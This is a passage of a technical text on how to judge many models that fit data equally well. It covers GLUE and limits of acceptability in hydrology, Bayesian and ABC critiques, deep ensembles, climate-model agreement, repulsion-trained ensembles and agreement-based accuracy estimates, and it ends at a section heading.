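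In GLUE, "likelihood" has a looser meaning than in statistics, where it is the probability of the data given a model. A GLUE weight can be any measure that is higher for better runs and zero for rejected ones. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency was a common choice. Users can also favour the better runs more strongly, for example by raising the score to a power. A run that scores 0.8 has 1.14 times the weight of one that scores 0.7, but 3.8 times the weight if both scores are raised to the tenth power.

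The fifth step is the hardest to justify because scores run continuously from very good to very poor, with no gap between acceptable and unacceptable runs. In a preliminary analysis in 1985, Hornberger and colleagues classed the top 30% of their runs as behavioural. This rule keeps 30% of the runs however bad they are, so it can never show that a model is inadequate.

### Limits on every observation

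In the manifesto, Beven proposes a stricter test. The modeller sets a lower and an upper limit around each observation, and keeps a parameter set Θ only if the model's output M stays between them every time:

Qmin(t) < M(Θ, t) < Qmax(t) for every observation Q(t)

These are the *limits of acceptability*. They have to allow for more than instrument error, because a simulated quantity and a measured one may not be the same quantity even when they share a name. Beven (2018), in *On hypothesis testing in hydrology*, adds that modellers should derive the limits from the uncertainties in the data before running any simulation, and that the limits may depend on what the model is for.

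The simplest weight for an output within the limits is triangular. It is 1 if the output equals the observation and falls in a straight line to 0 at each limit. If the observation is 2 and the limits are 1 and 4, an output of 3 gets a weight of (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or 0.5.

The table applies this to the five invented discharges introduced at the start, with the same runs A and B and a new run C. The limits are relatively wide for the low flows and the peak, which are the hardest to measure. The weights are in brackets.

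| Day | Observed | Limits | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1–4 | 3 (0.50) | 2 (1.00) | 3 (0.50) |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5–5.5 | 4 (1.00) | 5 (0.33) | 5 (0.33) |
| 3 | 10 | 6–15 | 8 (0.50) | 9 (0.75) | 7 (0.25) |
| 4 | 6 | 4.5–7.5 | 6 (1.00) | 8 (0.00) | 7 (0.33) |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5–6 | 4 (0.67) | 3 (1.00) | 4 (0.67) |
| NSE | | | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Average weight | | | 0.73 | rejected | 0.42 |

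Run B fails because of day 4 alone, although its NSE equals run A's. Run C has more than twice run B's squared error, but it passes because its error stays within each day's limits. A modeller who kept every run with an NSE above 0.7 would have kept B and rejected C.

The modeller still has to combine the daily weights into one weight per run, and Beven allows several ways to do this. Averaging them gives run A 64% of the total weight and run C 36%, while multiplying them gives run A 95%. If run A predicts a peak of 14 for the next storm and run C predicts 9, the weighted prediction is 12.2 when the daily weights are averaged and 13.7 when they are multiplied. The observations give no reason to prefer either method.

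The models that pass may also all err in the same direction. On day 3, runs A and C give 8 and 7 when the river carried 10, so the range between them misses the observed peak, as it misses the observations on days 1 and 5. Beven notes that the range of all the behavioural models could miss every observation in the calibration period even though each model stayed within the limits. GLUE's prediction limits therefore do not guarantee that a given share of future observations will fall inside them. He suggests recording how far these models deviate from the observations and allowing for this in predictions. This requires knowing how the deviations change with conditions.

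### When hardly anything passes

Beven traces the method in geophysics back to 1968, when the seismologist Frank Press used it to study the Earth's interior. Press drew random values for the Earth's properties at 23 depths and interpolated them to 88 layers. Each model had to match the Earth's mass and moment of inertia, the travel times of earthquake waves, and 97 periods at which the whole Earth vibrates. Of five million models, six passed. Press then rejected three of these as implausible because their density hardly changed through the deep mantle. The standard Earth model of the time also failed the tests.

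The standard model's failure was informative because anyone defending it had to say which limit was too tight. The models that passed are less informative, since another five million draws would probably have produced a few different ones. Press discussed a further constraint that would have left a single model, but wrote that, however reasonable, it was "not founded in either theory or experiment".

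Sometimes no model passes. In 1996, Parkin and colleagues tested a detailed catchment model against 13 limits of acceptability, and every parameter set failed 10 of them. An ordinary calibration would still have returned a best set, and the modeller might have used it.

Van Straten and Keesman had the same difficulty in 1991 with a model of algae in Lake Veluwe, in the Netherlands. No run of their simplest model passed until they widened their limits by 50%, which they said they did to allow for the apparent error in the model's structure. Beven doesn't object to widening limits if the modeller discloses and justifies it. But the researchers relaxed these limits because the model had failed the original ones, so the runs that then passed are weak evidence for the model. The most informative result is how much they had to widen the limits.

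A good model may also be rejected because it was given the wrong rainfall or because the gauge was faulty. The longer the record, the harder it is for even a correct model to pass every time. If a correct model had a 99.9% chance of staying within the limits on any one day, and the days were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of staying within them for 1,000 days. The modeller has to make the limits wide enough to allow for this, or remove bad data first.

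*Concepts of Information Content and Likelihood in Parameter Calibration for Hydrological Simulation* (2014), an avowed polemic from the GLUE side, argues that modellers should not calibrate on storms in which more water apparently left the catchment than fell on it. But it warns that modellers who remove data could end up dismissing every storm their model cannot fit, so it proposes judging the data before running any model. The modeller groups storms by their rainfall and by how wet the catchment was beforehand, then looks for storms whose discharge differs greatly from the rest of their group. Even then, it may be hard to tell an unusual storm, which would be a valuable test, from a faulty record.

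Beven also suggests testing rainfall and parameters together, by running each parameter set with several plausible versions of the rainfall. This helps keep good parameter sets from being rejected because of gauge errors. But a set may then pass only with a particular correction to the rainfall, and nobody knows which correction to apply to the next storm.

### Are the weights probabilities?

Statisticians object less to keeping many models than to how GLUE weights them. Mantovan and Todini (2006) called GLUE incoherent, meaning that it does not use data as probability theory requires. If errors are random, uncertainty should shrink as observations accumulate. Martina and Mantovan (2007) repeated the complaint that GLUE extracts information from observations inefficiently.

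A one-parameter model shows what they mean. Suppose discharge is a fixed fraction b of rainfall, plus independent random errors. For any b, the average squared error is

s² + r (b − b̂)²

where b̂ is the best-fitting value, s² is the average squared error at b̂, and r is the average squared rainfall. A modeller who keeps every b with a squared error at most 10% above the lowest accepts values up to 0.32 × √(s²/r) on either side of b̂. The length of the record does not appear in this expression. An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(s²/r)/√N on either side, where N is the number of observations. With 10 observations, the accepted range is about half as wide as the confidence interval. With 100 it is 1.6 times as wide, and with 10,000 it is 16 times as wide.

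*Appraisal of the generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) method* (Stedinger, Vogel and colleagues, 2008) reports that GLUE fails to achieve its purpose when modellers use such informal weights. A 2008 conference paper of the same title describes the test, which used a rainfall-runoff model so simple that calibrating it was a linear regression. Exact formulas exist for the uncertainty in a linear regression, and GLUE's results generally disagreed with them. The results agreed when the researchers used a likelihood that matched the actual distribution of the errors. They concluded that an arbitrary likelihood gives arbitrary results that scientists should not use.

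Beven and his colleagues accept part of this. Beven, Smith and Freer (2008), in *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?*, present formal Bayesian calibration as a special case of GLUE, suitable for modellers who are prepared to make very strong assumptions about the errors. They object to making those assumptions for real rivers, where a formal likelihood can be extremely selective. For N independent errors with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the likelihood of a model, using its own error variance σ², is proportional to

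(σ²)^(−N/2)

If two runs cover 1,000 days and the second has an error variance 2% larger than the first, its likelihood is lower by a factor of 1.02 to the power of 500, or about 20,000. If the first run had an NSE of 0.850, the second would have 0.847. A hydrologist would call these fits the same, but the formula gives the second run almost no weight relative to the first. With ten years of daily data, the same 2% difference lowers the likelihood by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁵.

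The calculation is correct if the 1,000 errors are independent and come from one fixed distribution. In that case, even a small difference in fit, repeated over many days, is strong evidence. But if a river model's prediction is too low today, it is usually too low tomorrow. If the 1,000 errors contain only as much information as 50 independent ones, the factor falls from 20,000 to 1.6.

The statisticians can answer that a good error model includes such dependence, and that the modeller can check its assumptions against the actual errors. This is a real advantage over an informal weight, which involves no checkable assumptions about the errors. The 2014 polemic argues in reply that the most troublesome errors are epistemic, meaning that they come from lack of knowledge, as when a storm misses every gauge. The pattern of these errors may differ from one event to the next, so errors that looked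 random during calibration may be quite different during prediction. A longer record may also bring new kinds of error, so the uncertainty need not shrink steadily.

The critics are right about what the weights mean. If GLUE uses an informal weight, its 5% and 95% limits do not contain the true discharge with 90% probability. The polemic itself says that no method that tries to allow for epistemic error can ensure a formal probabilistic interpretation. Beven is also right to criticise formal likelihoods, because they can give very precise answers that depend on an assumption about errors that few river records satisfy. But this doesn't make GLUE's wider limits the right width. In the one-parameter example, the width came from the 10% margin the modeller chose.

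### GLUE as approximate Bayesian computation

A later interpretation relates GLUE to approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which makes some of GLUE's assumptions easier to see. Statisticians use ABC for models that they can simulate but whose likelihood they cannot calculate. In its simplest form, researchers draw parameter values from a prior distribution, which expresses their assumptions about those values before seeing the data. They simulate a data set with each draw and keep the draws whose simulated data are close enough to the real data. *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes this as replacing the likelihood with a smoothed version that weights simulated data by their closeness to the observations.

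Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) is very similar to steps 2 to 5 of GLUE. Sadegh and Vrugt (2013), in *Bridging the gap between GLUE and formal statistical approaches*, treat the limits of acceptability as a special variant of ABC. Scheidegger, Rieckermann and colleagues (2013) were less convinced. In *Interactive comment on "Approximate Bayesian Computation in hydrologic modeling"*, an open review of Sadegh and Vrugt's work, they wrote that the two methods might appear similar at first glance. One difference is that ABC normally uses models with random output, so two simulations from the same parameters differ. Most river models give the same output every time, so the width of the limits has to account for all the error.

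Keeping every model that passes and rejecting the rest implies an assumption about error. *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results under the assumption of model error* (Wilkinson, 2008) shows that ABC is exact if the error between the model and the data is assumed to be uniform. If the researcher compares summaries of the data instead of the data themselves, the summaries must also preserve all the information about the parameters. For a river model, uniform error means that each observation is equally likely to deviate from the model's output by any amount within the limits, and cannot deviate by more. Anyone who accepts this, and accepts that all values in the parameter ranges were equally likely beforehand, can treat the models that pass as equally probable.

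The result also applies to weights that fall with distance, such as triangular weights. Multiplying these amounts to assuming independent errors with a triangular distribution. If one run gets a weight of 0.70 on each of 1,000 days and another gets 0.69, the products differ by a factor of about 1.8 million. A modeller who multiplies the weights is therefore as selective as the formal methods Beven criticises. Averaging the weights separates the runs much less, but the averaged weights no longer follow from assuming independent daily errors.

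Schmon, Cannon and Knoblauch (2020), in *Generalized Posteriors in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, likewise read the accept-or-reject step as an implicit error model. They argue that this model is invariably wrong, but that accepting imperfect matches may still be useful because it can make the results less sensitive to faults in the simulator. This is close to Beven's reason for tolerating some misfit. If the step is read this way, hydrologists and statisticians can debate the more specific question of whether a given set of limits reasonably describes the errors on a given river.

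### Small trees and random networks

Machine-learning researchers also collect all the models that pass. They often call the near-optimal set a *Rashomon set*, after the effect that Breiman named, and define it by a margin ε above the lowest loss:

loss(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest loss in the model class

This test is relative, like keeping the top 30% of runs. The best model always passes, even if it is poor, so a developer who finds a thousand passing models has not learned whether any of them is good enough to use. Limits of acceptability, by contrast, can reject every model in the class.

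For some types of model, a program can find every passing model without sampling. Rui Xin, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues did this in 2022 for sparse decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions and has a label at the end of each branch, and a sparse tree has few branches. There are far too many possible trees to build one by one, so the program discards whole families of trees that cannot pass.

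Suppose the best tree mislabels 100 of 1,000 cases and the margin is 10%, so a tree passes if it mislabels at most 110 (ignoring the penalty that the method adds for each branch). If one finished branch mislabels 115 cases, every tree that contains it fails. The program can skip all of these trees without missing any that pass.

A complete list of the trees that reach the required accuracy supports conclusions that a sample cannot. If every tree on the list uses a person's age, then no tree of that kind can reach that accuracy on those data without using age. A researcher who had sampled a thousand good trees could say only that all of those thousand used age. The conclusion from the complete list still applies only to trees built from the same questions and scored on the same data. A different kind of model might be as accurate without age.

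Nobody can list all the networks that fit the training data, but for a very small task one can sample them at random. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments of this kind. One of the methods, "guess and check", draws all of a network's weights at random, tests the network on the training pictures, and draws again if it labels even one wrongly. It never adjusts a weight, so it is rejection sampling, the same procedure as GLUE with a pass mark of 100%.

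Chiang and colleagues tested the common explanation that trained networks work on new pictures because gradient descent favours good settings of the weights over the many others that would fit the training data. With very few training pictures, networks found by guess and check were about as accurate on new pictures as networks trained by gradient descent. At this scale, then, gradient descent was not necessary for good held-out performance, and a random network that fits the training data is typically about as good. The comparison used ordinary test pictures, so it doesn't show whether the two groups would react alike to a distribution shift.

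### Why blind drawing fails for larger models

Drawing networks at random until one passes becomes infeasible as the number of constraints grows. If there are two labels and a random network has an independent one-half chance of labelling each picture correctly, it will fit 10 pictures about once in 1,000 draws and 30 pictures about once in a billion. For 1,000 pictures, the chance is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. A real network's answers are not independent across pictures, so these figures are only a rough guide, but no plausible correction would make it feasible to find a network that fits a million photographs by random drawing.

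Having many parameters causes a similar problem. If 54% of each parameter's range were acceptable, as in the earlier calculation for MAGIC, about one set in two billion would pass with 35 parameters, and about one in 10²⁷ with 100. Parameters that barely affect the output make passing more likely, because almost any value of them is acceptable. But even if 99% of each range were acceptable, a model with 10,000 parameters would pass about once in 10⁴⁴ draws.

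Faster computers help only with smaller models. In one case Beven mentions, hydrologists could run billions of samples within a few days, but a global climate model is so slow that researchers can compare only a few runs. Modellers can save effort by sampling mostly where earlier runs did well. They may then miss a small group of good parameter sets elsewhere, so Beven suggests still drawing a few from the regions that look bad. He also recommends adding more draws and checking whether the prediction limits still change.

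Retraining a network from new seeds reliably finds other near-optimal networks, but it finds some far more often than others. If 90 of 100 seeds give the same answer, the developer can estimate how often this training procedure produces that answer, but can't conclude that 90% of all near-optimal networks would agree.

### What can a modeller claim for the survivors?

Suppose a modeller draws a million parameter sets and 2,000 of them pass. For the peak flow in a severe storm, the weighted prediction limits are 300 and 450 cubic metres per second. The study supports the conclusion that the peak should be somewhere near this range, provided that one of the passing sets describes the river well enough, the rainfall record and the limits for passing were reasonable, and models that passed on the old record remain acceptable in the severe storm.

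The modeller can change the range of predictions without any new observations. Widening the limits of acceptability lets in more parameter sets, and a second type of model may add different predictions. Drawing values at random also requires the modeller to choose a distribution. If a soil store's capacity is between 1 and 1,000 mm and every value is equally likely, 90% of the draws are above 100 mm. If the modeller draws evenly on a logarithmic scale, which is also common, only a third are. Where the observations barely constrain the capacity, this choice directly affects the predictions, just as the spread of the epidemic forecasts depended on how the researchers had chosen their starting guesses.

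The claim also applies to whole parameter sets, not to single values. Beven warns that even a set combining the most common value of each parameter among the sets that passed may fail.

The assumption about the future is the hardest to defend, because passing tests against past data cannot establish it. Each further test a model passes gives some more reason to rely on it, especially if the conditions differ from those of earlier tests. Beven calls this increasing confirmation and distinguishes it from proof that the model is valid. If a model's output later falls outside the limits, the modeller rejects that model and uses the rest for the next prediction.

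When no parameter set passes, the conclusion is also conditional. The modeller knows only that none of the sets sampled from those ranges stayed within the limits when run with that rainfall data. The equations may be wrong, the data may be wrong, or the sampling may have missed a good set. The modeller then has to find out which, and Beven thinks better measurement would be one of the most effective ways to make such tests more rigorous.

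## What does agreement or spread within an ensemble show?

A modeller who keeps several models that fit has an ensemble, a group of models run on the same problem. The average of the members' predictions is usually more accurate than a typical member's prediction, and many people also use the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. The spread can be a poor measure of uncertainty even when the average is accurate.

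For squared error, the connection between the two is exact:

(error of the average)² = average of the members' squared errors − average squared distance of the members from their average

Suppose three river models predict flood peaks of 8, 10 and 15, which average 11. If the river peaks at 10, the models' squared errors average 9.7. Their spread, measured as the average squared distance from 11, is 8.7. The average prediction has a squared error of 1, which is the difference between those two figures. It is therefore more accurate than the typical model, though less accurate than the one that predicted 10. If the river peaks at 20 instead, the average prediction is wrong by 9, but the spread is still 8.7. The spread depends only on the predictions, so an error that all the models share does not affect it.

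Partly shared errors have a similar effect. Suppose each member's typical error is s, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.9. In a large ensemble, the members typically lie about 0.32 s from their average, while the average is typically about 0.95 s from the truth. Using the spread to estimate the average's error would therefore give a figure about three times too small, and adding more members of the same kind would not help.

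### Deep ensembles

Developers had long averaged neural networks to gain accuracy. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) tested whether such groups also give good estimates of uncertainty. A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of about five networks that are trained on all the data and differ only in their random seeds. The researchers also tried giving each network a different random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, and the results got worse.

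To predict a quantity, each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², which is its own estimate of the noise in the outcome. The ensemble's variance is

average of the members' σ² + variance of the members' μ

The second term is the members' disagreement. It adds nothing if they all predict the same mean.

Averaging the networks' predictions reduced errors on ImageNet, where one network mislabelled 22.2% of the pictures, five together 19.1% and ten together 18.7%. The uncertainty estimates also looked sensible. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters, adding members made the ensemble's predictions less confident. The members agreed most about the letter I because it resembles the 1s in the training data, but all of them were wrong, since no digit is a correct label for a letter.

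### How well does the spread hold up after a shift?

Ten years later, the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) still rates deep ensembles as the gold standard, because separately trained networks can arrive at quite different solutions. Their uncertainty estimates can nevertheless be inaccurate. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble had the best accuracy and calibration (here, how well a network's confidence matches how often it is right, not the fitting of parameters) of the methods compared. The average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, but about 21 points on the most heavily corrupted ones, where accuracy fell from 95% to 58%. The members' disagreement rose almost fivefold on those pictures, which was too little to reflect the drop in accuracy.

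Sometimes the extra members of an ensemble add almost nothing. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested networks that make predictions about linked points, such as people in a social network. Performance dropped considerably after a shift to differently linked parts of two data sets. Yet an ensemble of five networks gave the true outcomes a likelihood less than 1% higher than a single network did on one data set, and less than 3% higher on the other.

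Ensemble members can share an error, as happened with networks trained to imitate slow crash simulations. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), researchers trained ten such networks from different seeds to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. Nine had held-out errors between 2.45% and 2.50%, about half the error of a rival method. The researchers then drew a band of two standard deviations on either side of the ensemble's average. If the errors were normal and the spread measured them correctly, this band would contain the truth about 95% of the time. It contained the truth only 5% of the time at one point on the beam in one test crash, where the members agreed closely but were all wrong in the same direction. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on similar engineering networks, warns that an ensemble does not compare a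 new input with the training data. It can flag an unfamiliar input only if the members happen to respond to it differently, so developers have to test whether they do.

Two theoretical papers help to explain this mixed record. Both separate uncertainty that more data could reduce from randomness in the outcome itself. For yes-or-no predictions, the usual measure of the reducible part is

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

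Entropy here measures how uncertain a prediction is, from 0 bits for certainty to 1 bit for 50%. Disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two networks both predict 50%, both terms are 1 bit and the disagreement is 0, because the predictions are identical. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the average prediction is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits.

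*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) examines how much of this disagreement comes from the seed and how much from the particular data collected. Jain and Bates randomly reweighted the training cases many times and trained networks from several seeds on each version. In their experiments the seeds contributed most of the disagreement, which would explain why an ensemble that varies only the seed does so well. But their theory assumes that some setting of the network's weights describes the source of the data exactly, so it leaves out errors from an unsuitable model.

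Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) examine those errors in *Position*. They divide the error of a trained network into random variation, which differs between members, and bias, which remains after averaging over every seed and every data set of the same size. No ensemble estimate includes the bias, because measuring it requires knowing the truth. They demonstrated this on artificial data from a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where there is a lot. Training methods that discourage complicated functions kept a deep ensemble from following the oscillations. The members' predictions differed little there, and their errors were counted as noise in the data. A scientist reading the output would have concluded that more data would not help in that region, although it was where a better model would have helped most.

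### Where did the members come from?

The meaning of an ensemble's spread depends on how the ensemble was built. In GLUE, the spread reflects the chosen parameter ranges and the test for keeping a run. In an ensemble of models trained from different random seeds, it reflects one training procedure. Climate scientists often use ensembles of whatever models the world's research centres have built. These models were not chosen to cover the plausible descriptions of the climate, and they are not independent, because the centres borrow equations and code from one another.

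In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker examines what we can infer when every model in such a collection indicates that a hypothesis is true, for example that a region will become drier by a certain amount. She considers several arguments that the agreement supports the hypothesis and asks what each would need to succeed.

If at least one model in an ensemble is probably right about a hypothesis, and all the models agree that it is true, then the hypothesis is probably true. This argument is valid even if the models are not independent, but using it requires evidence that the ensemble probably contains a model that is right about this particular question. Such evidence could come from a good record on similar predictions, or from knowing that the ensemble covers the plausible alternatives well. Parker finds that climate scientists generally have neither for the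 detailed hypotheses that interest them. For example, reproducing last century's average temperature does not establish that a model can predict rainfall in one region under much stronger warming.

A more modest argument is that agreement should at least raise confidence in the hypothesis. How much depends on how likely the same agreement would be if the hypothesis were false. Suppose ten models would all predict drying with a probability of 0.9 if the region were going to dry. If they share a faulty description of clouds that tends to produce drying, they might also all predict it with a probability of 0.8 if the region were not going to dry. Someone who was 50% confident in drying should then become only 53% confident. If the ten models instead erred independently and each was right 70% of the time, their agreement would be about 4,800 times as likely if the hypothesis were true as if it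 were false. Parker concludes that the arguments she considered did not show that agreement among the climate models of the time warranted a significant increase in confidence. Her conclusion does not cover other support for a hypothesis, such as basic physics or past observations.

Her analysis also applies to networks retrained from new seeds, which can all make the same mistake because they share their data and training method. In the crash simulations, nine networks agreed to within a few millimetres, but this did little to show whether they were correct or shared a mistake.

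### Ten models trained to disagree

If agreement may only reflect how the members came about, a modeller can look for disagreement deliberately. Gikalo and colleagues did this with H2CM, a hybrid model of the global water and carbon cycles in which neural networks set the parameters of physical equations. Water returns from land to the air in three ways:

- transpiration, through the pores of plants
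- evaporation from the soil surface
- evaporation of rain caught on leaves

The researchers trained H2CM on estimates of the total of these three, along with river runoff, snow, water storage and several measures of plant growth. None of the data showed how the total was split, so too much transpiration can compensate for too little evaporation from the soil, as the two epidemic parameters described earlier compensated for each other. The split matters because the three parts respond differently to drought and irrigation.

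The estimated share of the total due to transpiration varied by only 0.031 from lowest to highest across ten trained copies that differed only in their random seed. A reader could easily have mistaken this agreement for a finding about the world's plants.

They then trained ten copies together and added a *repulsion loss*, a penalty for being close to another copy. Let μ be a copy's average transpiration over all places and times, and r its distance from a neighbouring copy's average. Each copy looks at the nearest neighbour above and the nearest below, and its penalty is

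τ × exp(−r/τ), for whichever neighbour is closer

A tiny constant in the definition of r keeps the calculation stable when two copies coincide. The researchers set τ to 0.1. A neighbour 0.05 away adds a penalty of 0.061, and one 0.3 away adds only 0.005, so the penalty pushes copies apart strongly when they are close and hardly at all once they are well separated.

Pushing the copies apart would prove nothing if they stopped fitting the observations. The researchers therefore want the lowest total penalty subject to a constraint on every copy:

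loss on the observations ≤ lowest loss reachable without repulsion + a small margin

At each training step, they remove from the repulsion any part that would change the fit, rather than solving this problem directly. In the linear model with weights w₁ + w₂ = 2, suppose repulsion would increase w₁ alone, a step in the direction (1, 0). This would change the sum of the weights and spoil the fit. Removing the step's component along (1, 1), the part that changes the sum, leaves (0.5, −0.5). The new step raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by the same amount, so every prediction on the training data stays the same.

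In practice, the usual training program, AdamW, rescales the step for each weight separately. If it tripled the second component, (0.5, −0.5) would become (0.5, −1.5), and the fit would change after all. The researchers' method, NANO, removes the harmful part after the rescaling and limits the size of the repulsion step. They compared it with two existing ways of combining objectives, PCGrad and Bloop, using the same repulsion loss. The figures are averages over three repeats of each ten-member ensemble, and a lower loss means a better fit.

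| How the ten members were trained | Median test loss | Worst member's test loss | Range of transpired share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds only | 1.919 | 2.130 | 0.031 |
| Repulsion with NANO | 1.876 | 2.034 | 0.491 |
| Repulsion with PCGrad | 1.887 | 2.163 | 0.621 |
| Repulsion with Bloop | 2.135 | 2.429 | 0.340 |

With NANO, the range was sixteen times as wide as with new seeds alone. A range of 0.491 means, for example, that one model could attribute 30% of total evaporation to plants and another 79%. The wider range did not depend on accepting poorer models, because no member fitted worse than the worst member of the seed ensemble, and the median fit was slightly better. Total evaporation did not vary much more between members than it did in the seed ensemble, so the members differed mainly in how they divided a similar total.

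PCGrad found an even wider range, but its worst members fitted as badly as the worst of the seed ensemble, or slightly worse. Whether 0.621 counts depends on the modeller's threshold for an acceptable fit, as in GLUE.

Gikalo and colleagues list several limitations. Each step leaves the fit only approximately unchanged, so small errors can accumulate over a long training run. Repulsion acts only between nearest neighbours, so 0.491 is a lower bound on the range that the data allow in this model. The method also takes longer, about 12 hours instead of 9 for an ensemble on ten processors. They did not test which parts of NANO matter or tune the strength of repulsion for each rival method, so the comparison with PCGrad and Bloop is less conclusive than the comparison with new seeds. They tested only one hybrid model and one unobserved quantity.

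The range also does not show which shares are more probable, because the repulsion loss spreads the members out regardless of which shares the evidence better supports. A modeller should therefore not treat the ten shares as equally likely, or their average as a best estimate. Some of the ten may be physically implausible for reasons that the training data do not include. The result does show that the seed ensemble's narrow range came from how the models were trained, because the same equations and observations allow a far wider one.

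### Forcing networks to use different evidence

The same question applies to the cues that image classifiers rely on. Teney and colleagues used the penalty mentioned earlier to make networks rely on different features. It is the squared cosine of the angle between the networks' gradients. A gradient lists how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. In the linear example with two identical inputs, the penalty is 0 for weights of (2, 0) and (0, 2), because the models rely on different inputs, and 0.5 for weights of (2, 0) and (1, 1).

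In one experiment, researchers trained networks on collages of four small pictures, showing a digit, a house number, a garment and a vehicle. Any one of the four was enough to give the correct label in training. In the test collages, only one picture still matched the label. Ordinary networks were about 99% accurate when that picture was the digit and at chance level when it was any of the others. Retraining from new seeds would have produced an ensemble whose members agreed with one another and all ignored the other three pictures.

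The penalty alone did not solve the problem, because networks can satisfy it by relying on different single pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural pictures. With both penalties, and some further training of each network on the parts of the picture it used most, the best of eight networks reached 91% on the house numbers, 81% on the garments and 67% on the vehicles, compared with 92%, 81% and 69% for networks trained directly for each test. Averaging the networks failed completely, even though their diversity had revealed the ambiguity.

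They repeated the experiment on the tumour images of Camelyon17, using a fixed network to extract features and retraining only the final classifier. New seeds gave almost identical classifiers, with 68.4% accuracy on a new hospital and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. From this seed ensemble alone, one might have concluded that the seed hardly matters on these images, although whole networks trained from ten seeds had varied widely on the same task. With the two constraints, the classifiers varied more, and the best of twelve averaged about 82%. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals did not identify the best classifier. They chose it using labels from the new hospital. Fewer than 1,000 labelled images would have been enough to rank the classifiers reliably.

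### Can disagreement predict accuracy?

Labelled data from the new conditions are often expensive, but unlabelled data are usually easy to get. Counting how often two networks give the same label to new pictures doesn't require knowing the correct labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses this count to estimate accuracy under the new conditions.

They built on the finding by Miller and colleagues that accuracy after a shift often lies on a straight line when plotted against ordinary accuracy. Baek and colleagues plotted the agreement of pairs of networks in the same way and found that, where accuracy follows a line, agreement usually follows nearly the same one. A developer can therefore find the line from unlabelled pictures, check that the points lie close to it, and use it to convert ordinary accuracy into an estimate for the new data. After the same rescaling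 Φ⁻¹ as before,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

where a and b come from the agreement line. A more refined version also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the new data. On most of the data sets where the line held, its average error was about 2 percentage points or less.

The table applies the simple version to a network with 95% ordinary accuracy. It uses the lines that Baek and colleagues report for two later datasets that imitate CIFAR-10.

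| New pictures | Variation the agreement line accounts for | Estimate from agreement | Value on the accuracy line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 99.7% | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 99.6% | 87.6% | 83.6% |

The accuracy estimate for CIFAR-10.2 is 4 percentage points too high, even though the plotted points lie almost perfectly on a line. The networks agreed more on those pictures than their accuracy justified. A developer without labels could not have detected this error, because the check tests only whether the agreement points form a line, not whether accuracy follows the same line.

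In two other cases the check did give a warning. The agreement line accounted for only 23% of the variation on Camelyon17 and 42% on iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs, and the refined estimates were wrong by about 5 points on average. One of the main rival methods was wrong by about 12 points on both datasets. The close match between the two lines also seems to be specific to neural networks. For random forests and other older classifiers, agreement sometimes followed a line, but its slope differed from that of the accuracy line.

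In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) worked out conditions under which this pattern occurs in random-feature models, the simplified networks that D'Amour and colleagues also analysed. But no such result can cover every shift. The method never uses labels from the new data, so if the correct labels changed but the pictures didn't, accuracy would fall and the estimate would stay the same. The method works when a shift makes the networks err in different ways, but they might all rely on a cue that no longer predicts the label, such as the ink marks the skin-lesion network used, and continue to agree.

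### Why disagreement proves more than agreement

One pair of models that fit acceptably but contradict each other is enough to show that the data do not settle the question, whatever the other members of the ensemble predict. Both models must be acceptable. In the crash experiment, training left the tenth network with a clearly worse fit, so its disagreement with the other nine was not evidence that the data were ambiguous. The difference must also exceed what measurement noise can explain. The conclusion applies only to the data combined with that type of model. The ten versions of H2CM show that H2CM's equations and those observations do not determine the transpired share, but a model with additional justified constraints might.

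Agreement within an ensemble would prove that the data determine the answer only if the ensemble included every acceptable model. A complete list of accurate decision trees can meet this condition for trees of one kind, but a set of models trained from different random seeds can't, because ten similar answers may just be the ones that training finds most easily. Agreement is stronger evidence if it persists after a deliberate search for models that disagree but fit as well. If repulsion had been unable to separate the ten versions of H2CM without worsening the fit, that would have been a reason to think the observations constrain the transpired share, though the search might have missed an alternative. Even then, the agreed share could be wrong if the equations or the observations contained an error common to all ten models.

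## What do stress tests and extra observations add to a good fit?

When several models fit equally well, modellers can try to tell them apart with a check that was not part of the fitting. D'Amour and colleagues treat a stress test as a check on a stated requirement. The developer first writes down how the network should behave, for example that it should recognise skin conditions equally well on every skin type, and then picks inputs that would reveal if it does not. Measuring held-out performance also checks a requirement, but only that the average error stays low on more data from the same source.

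### By group, by shift or by one change

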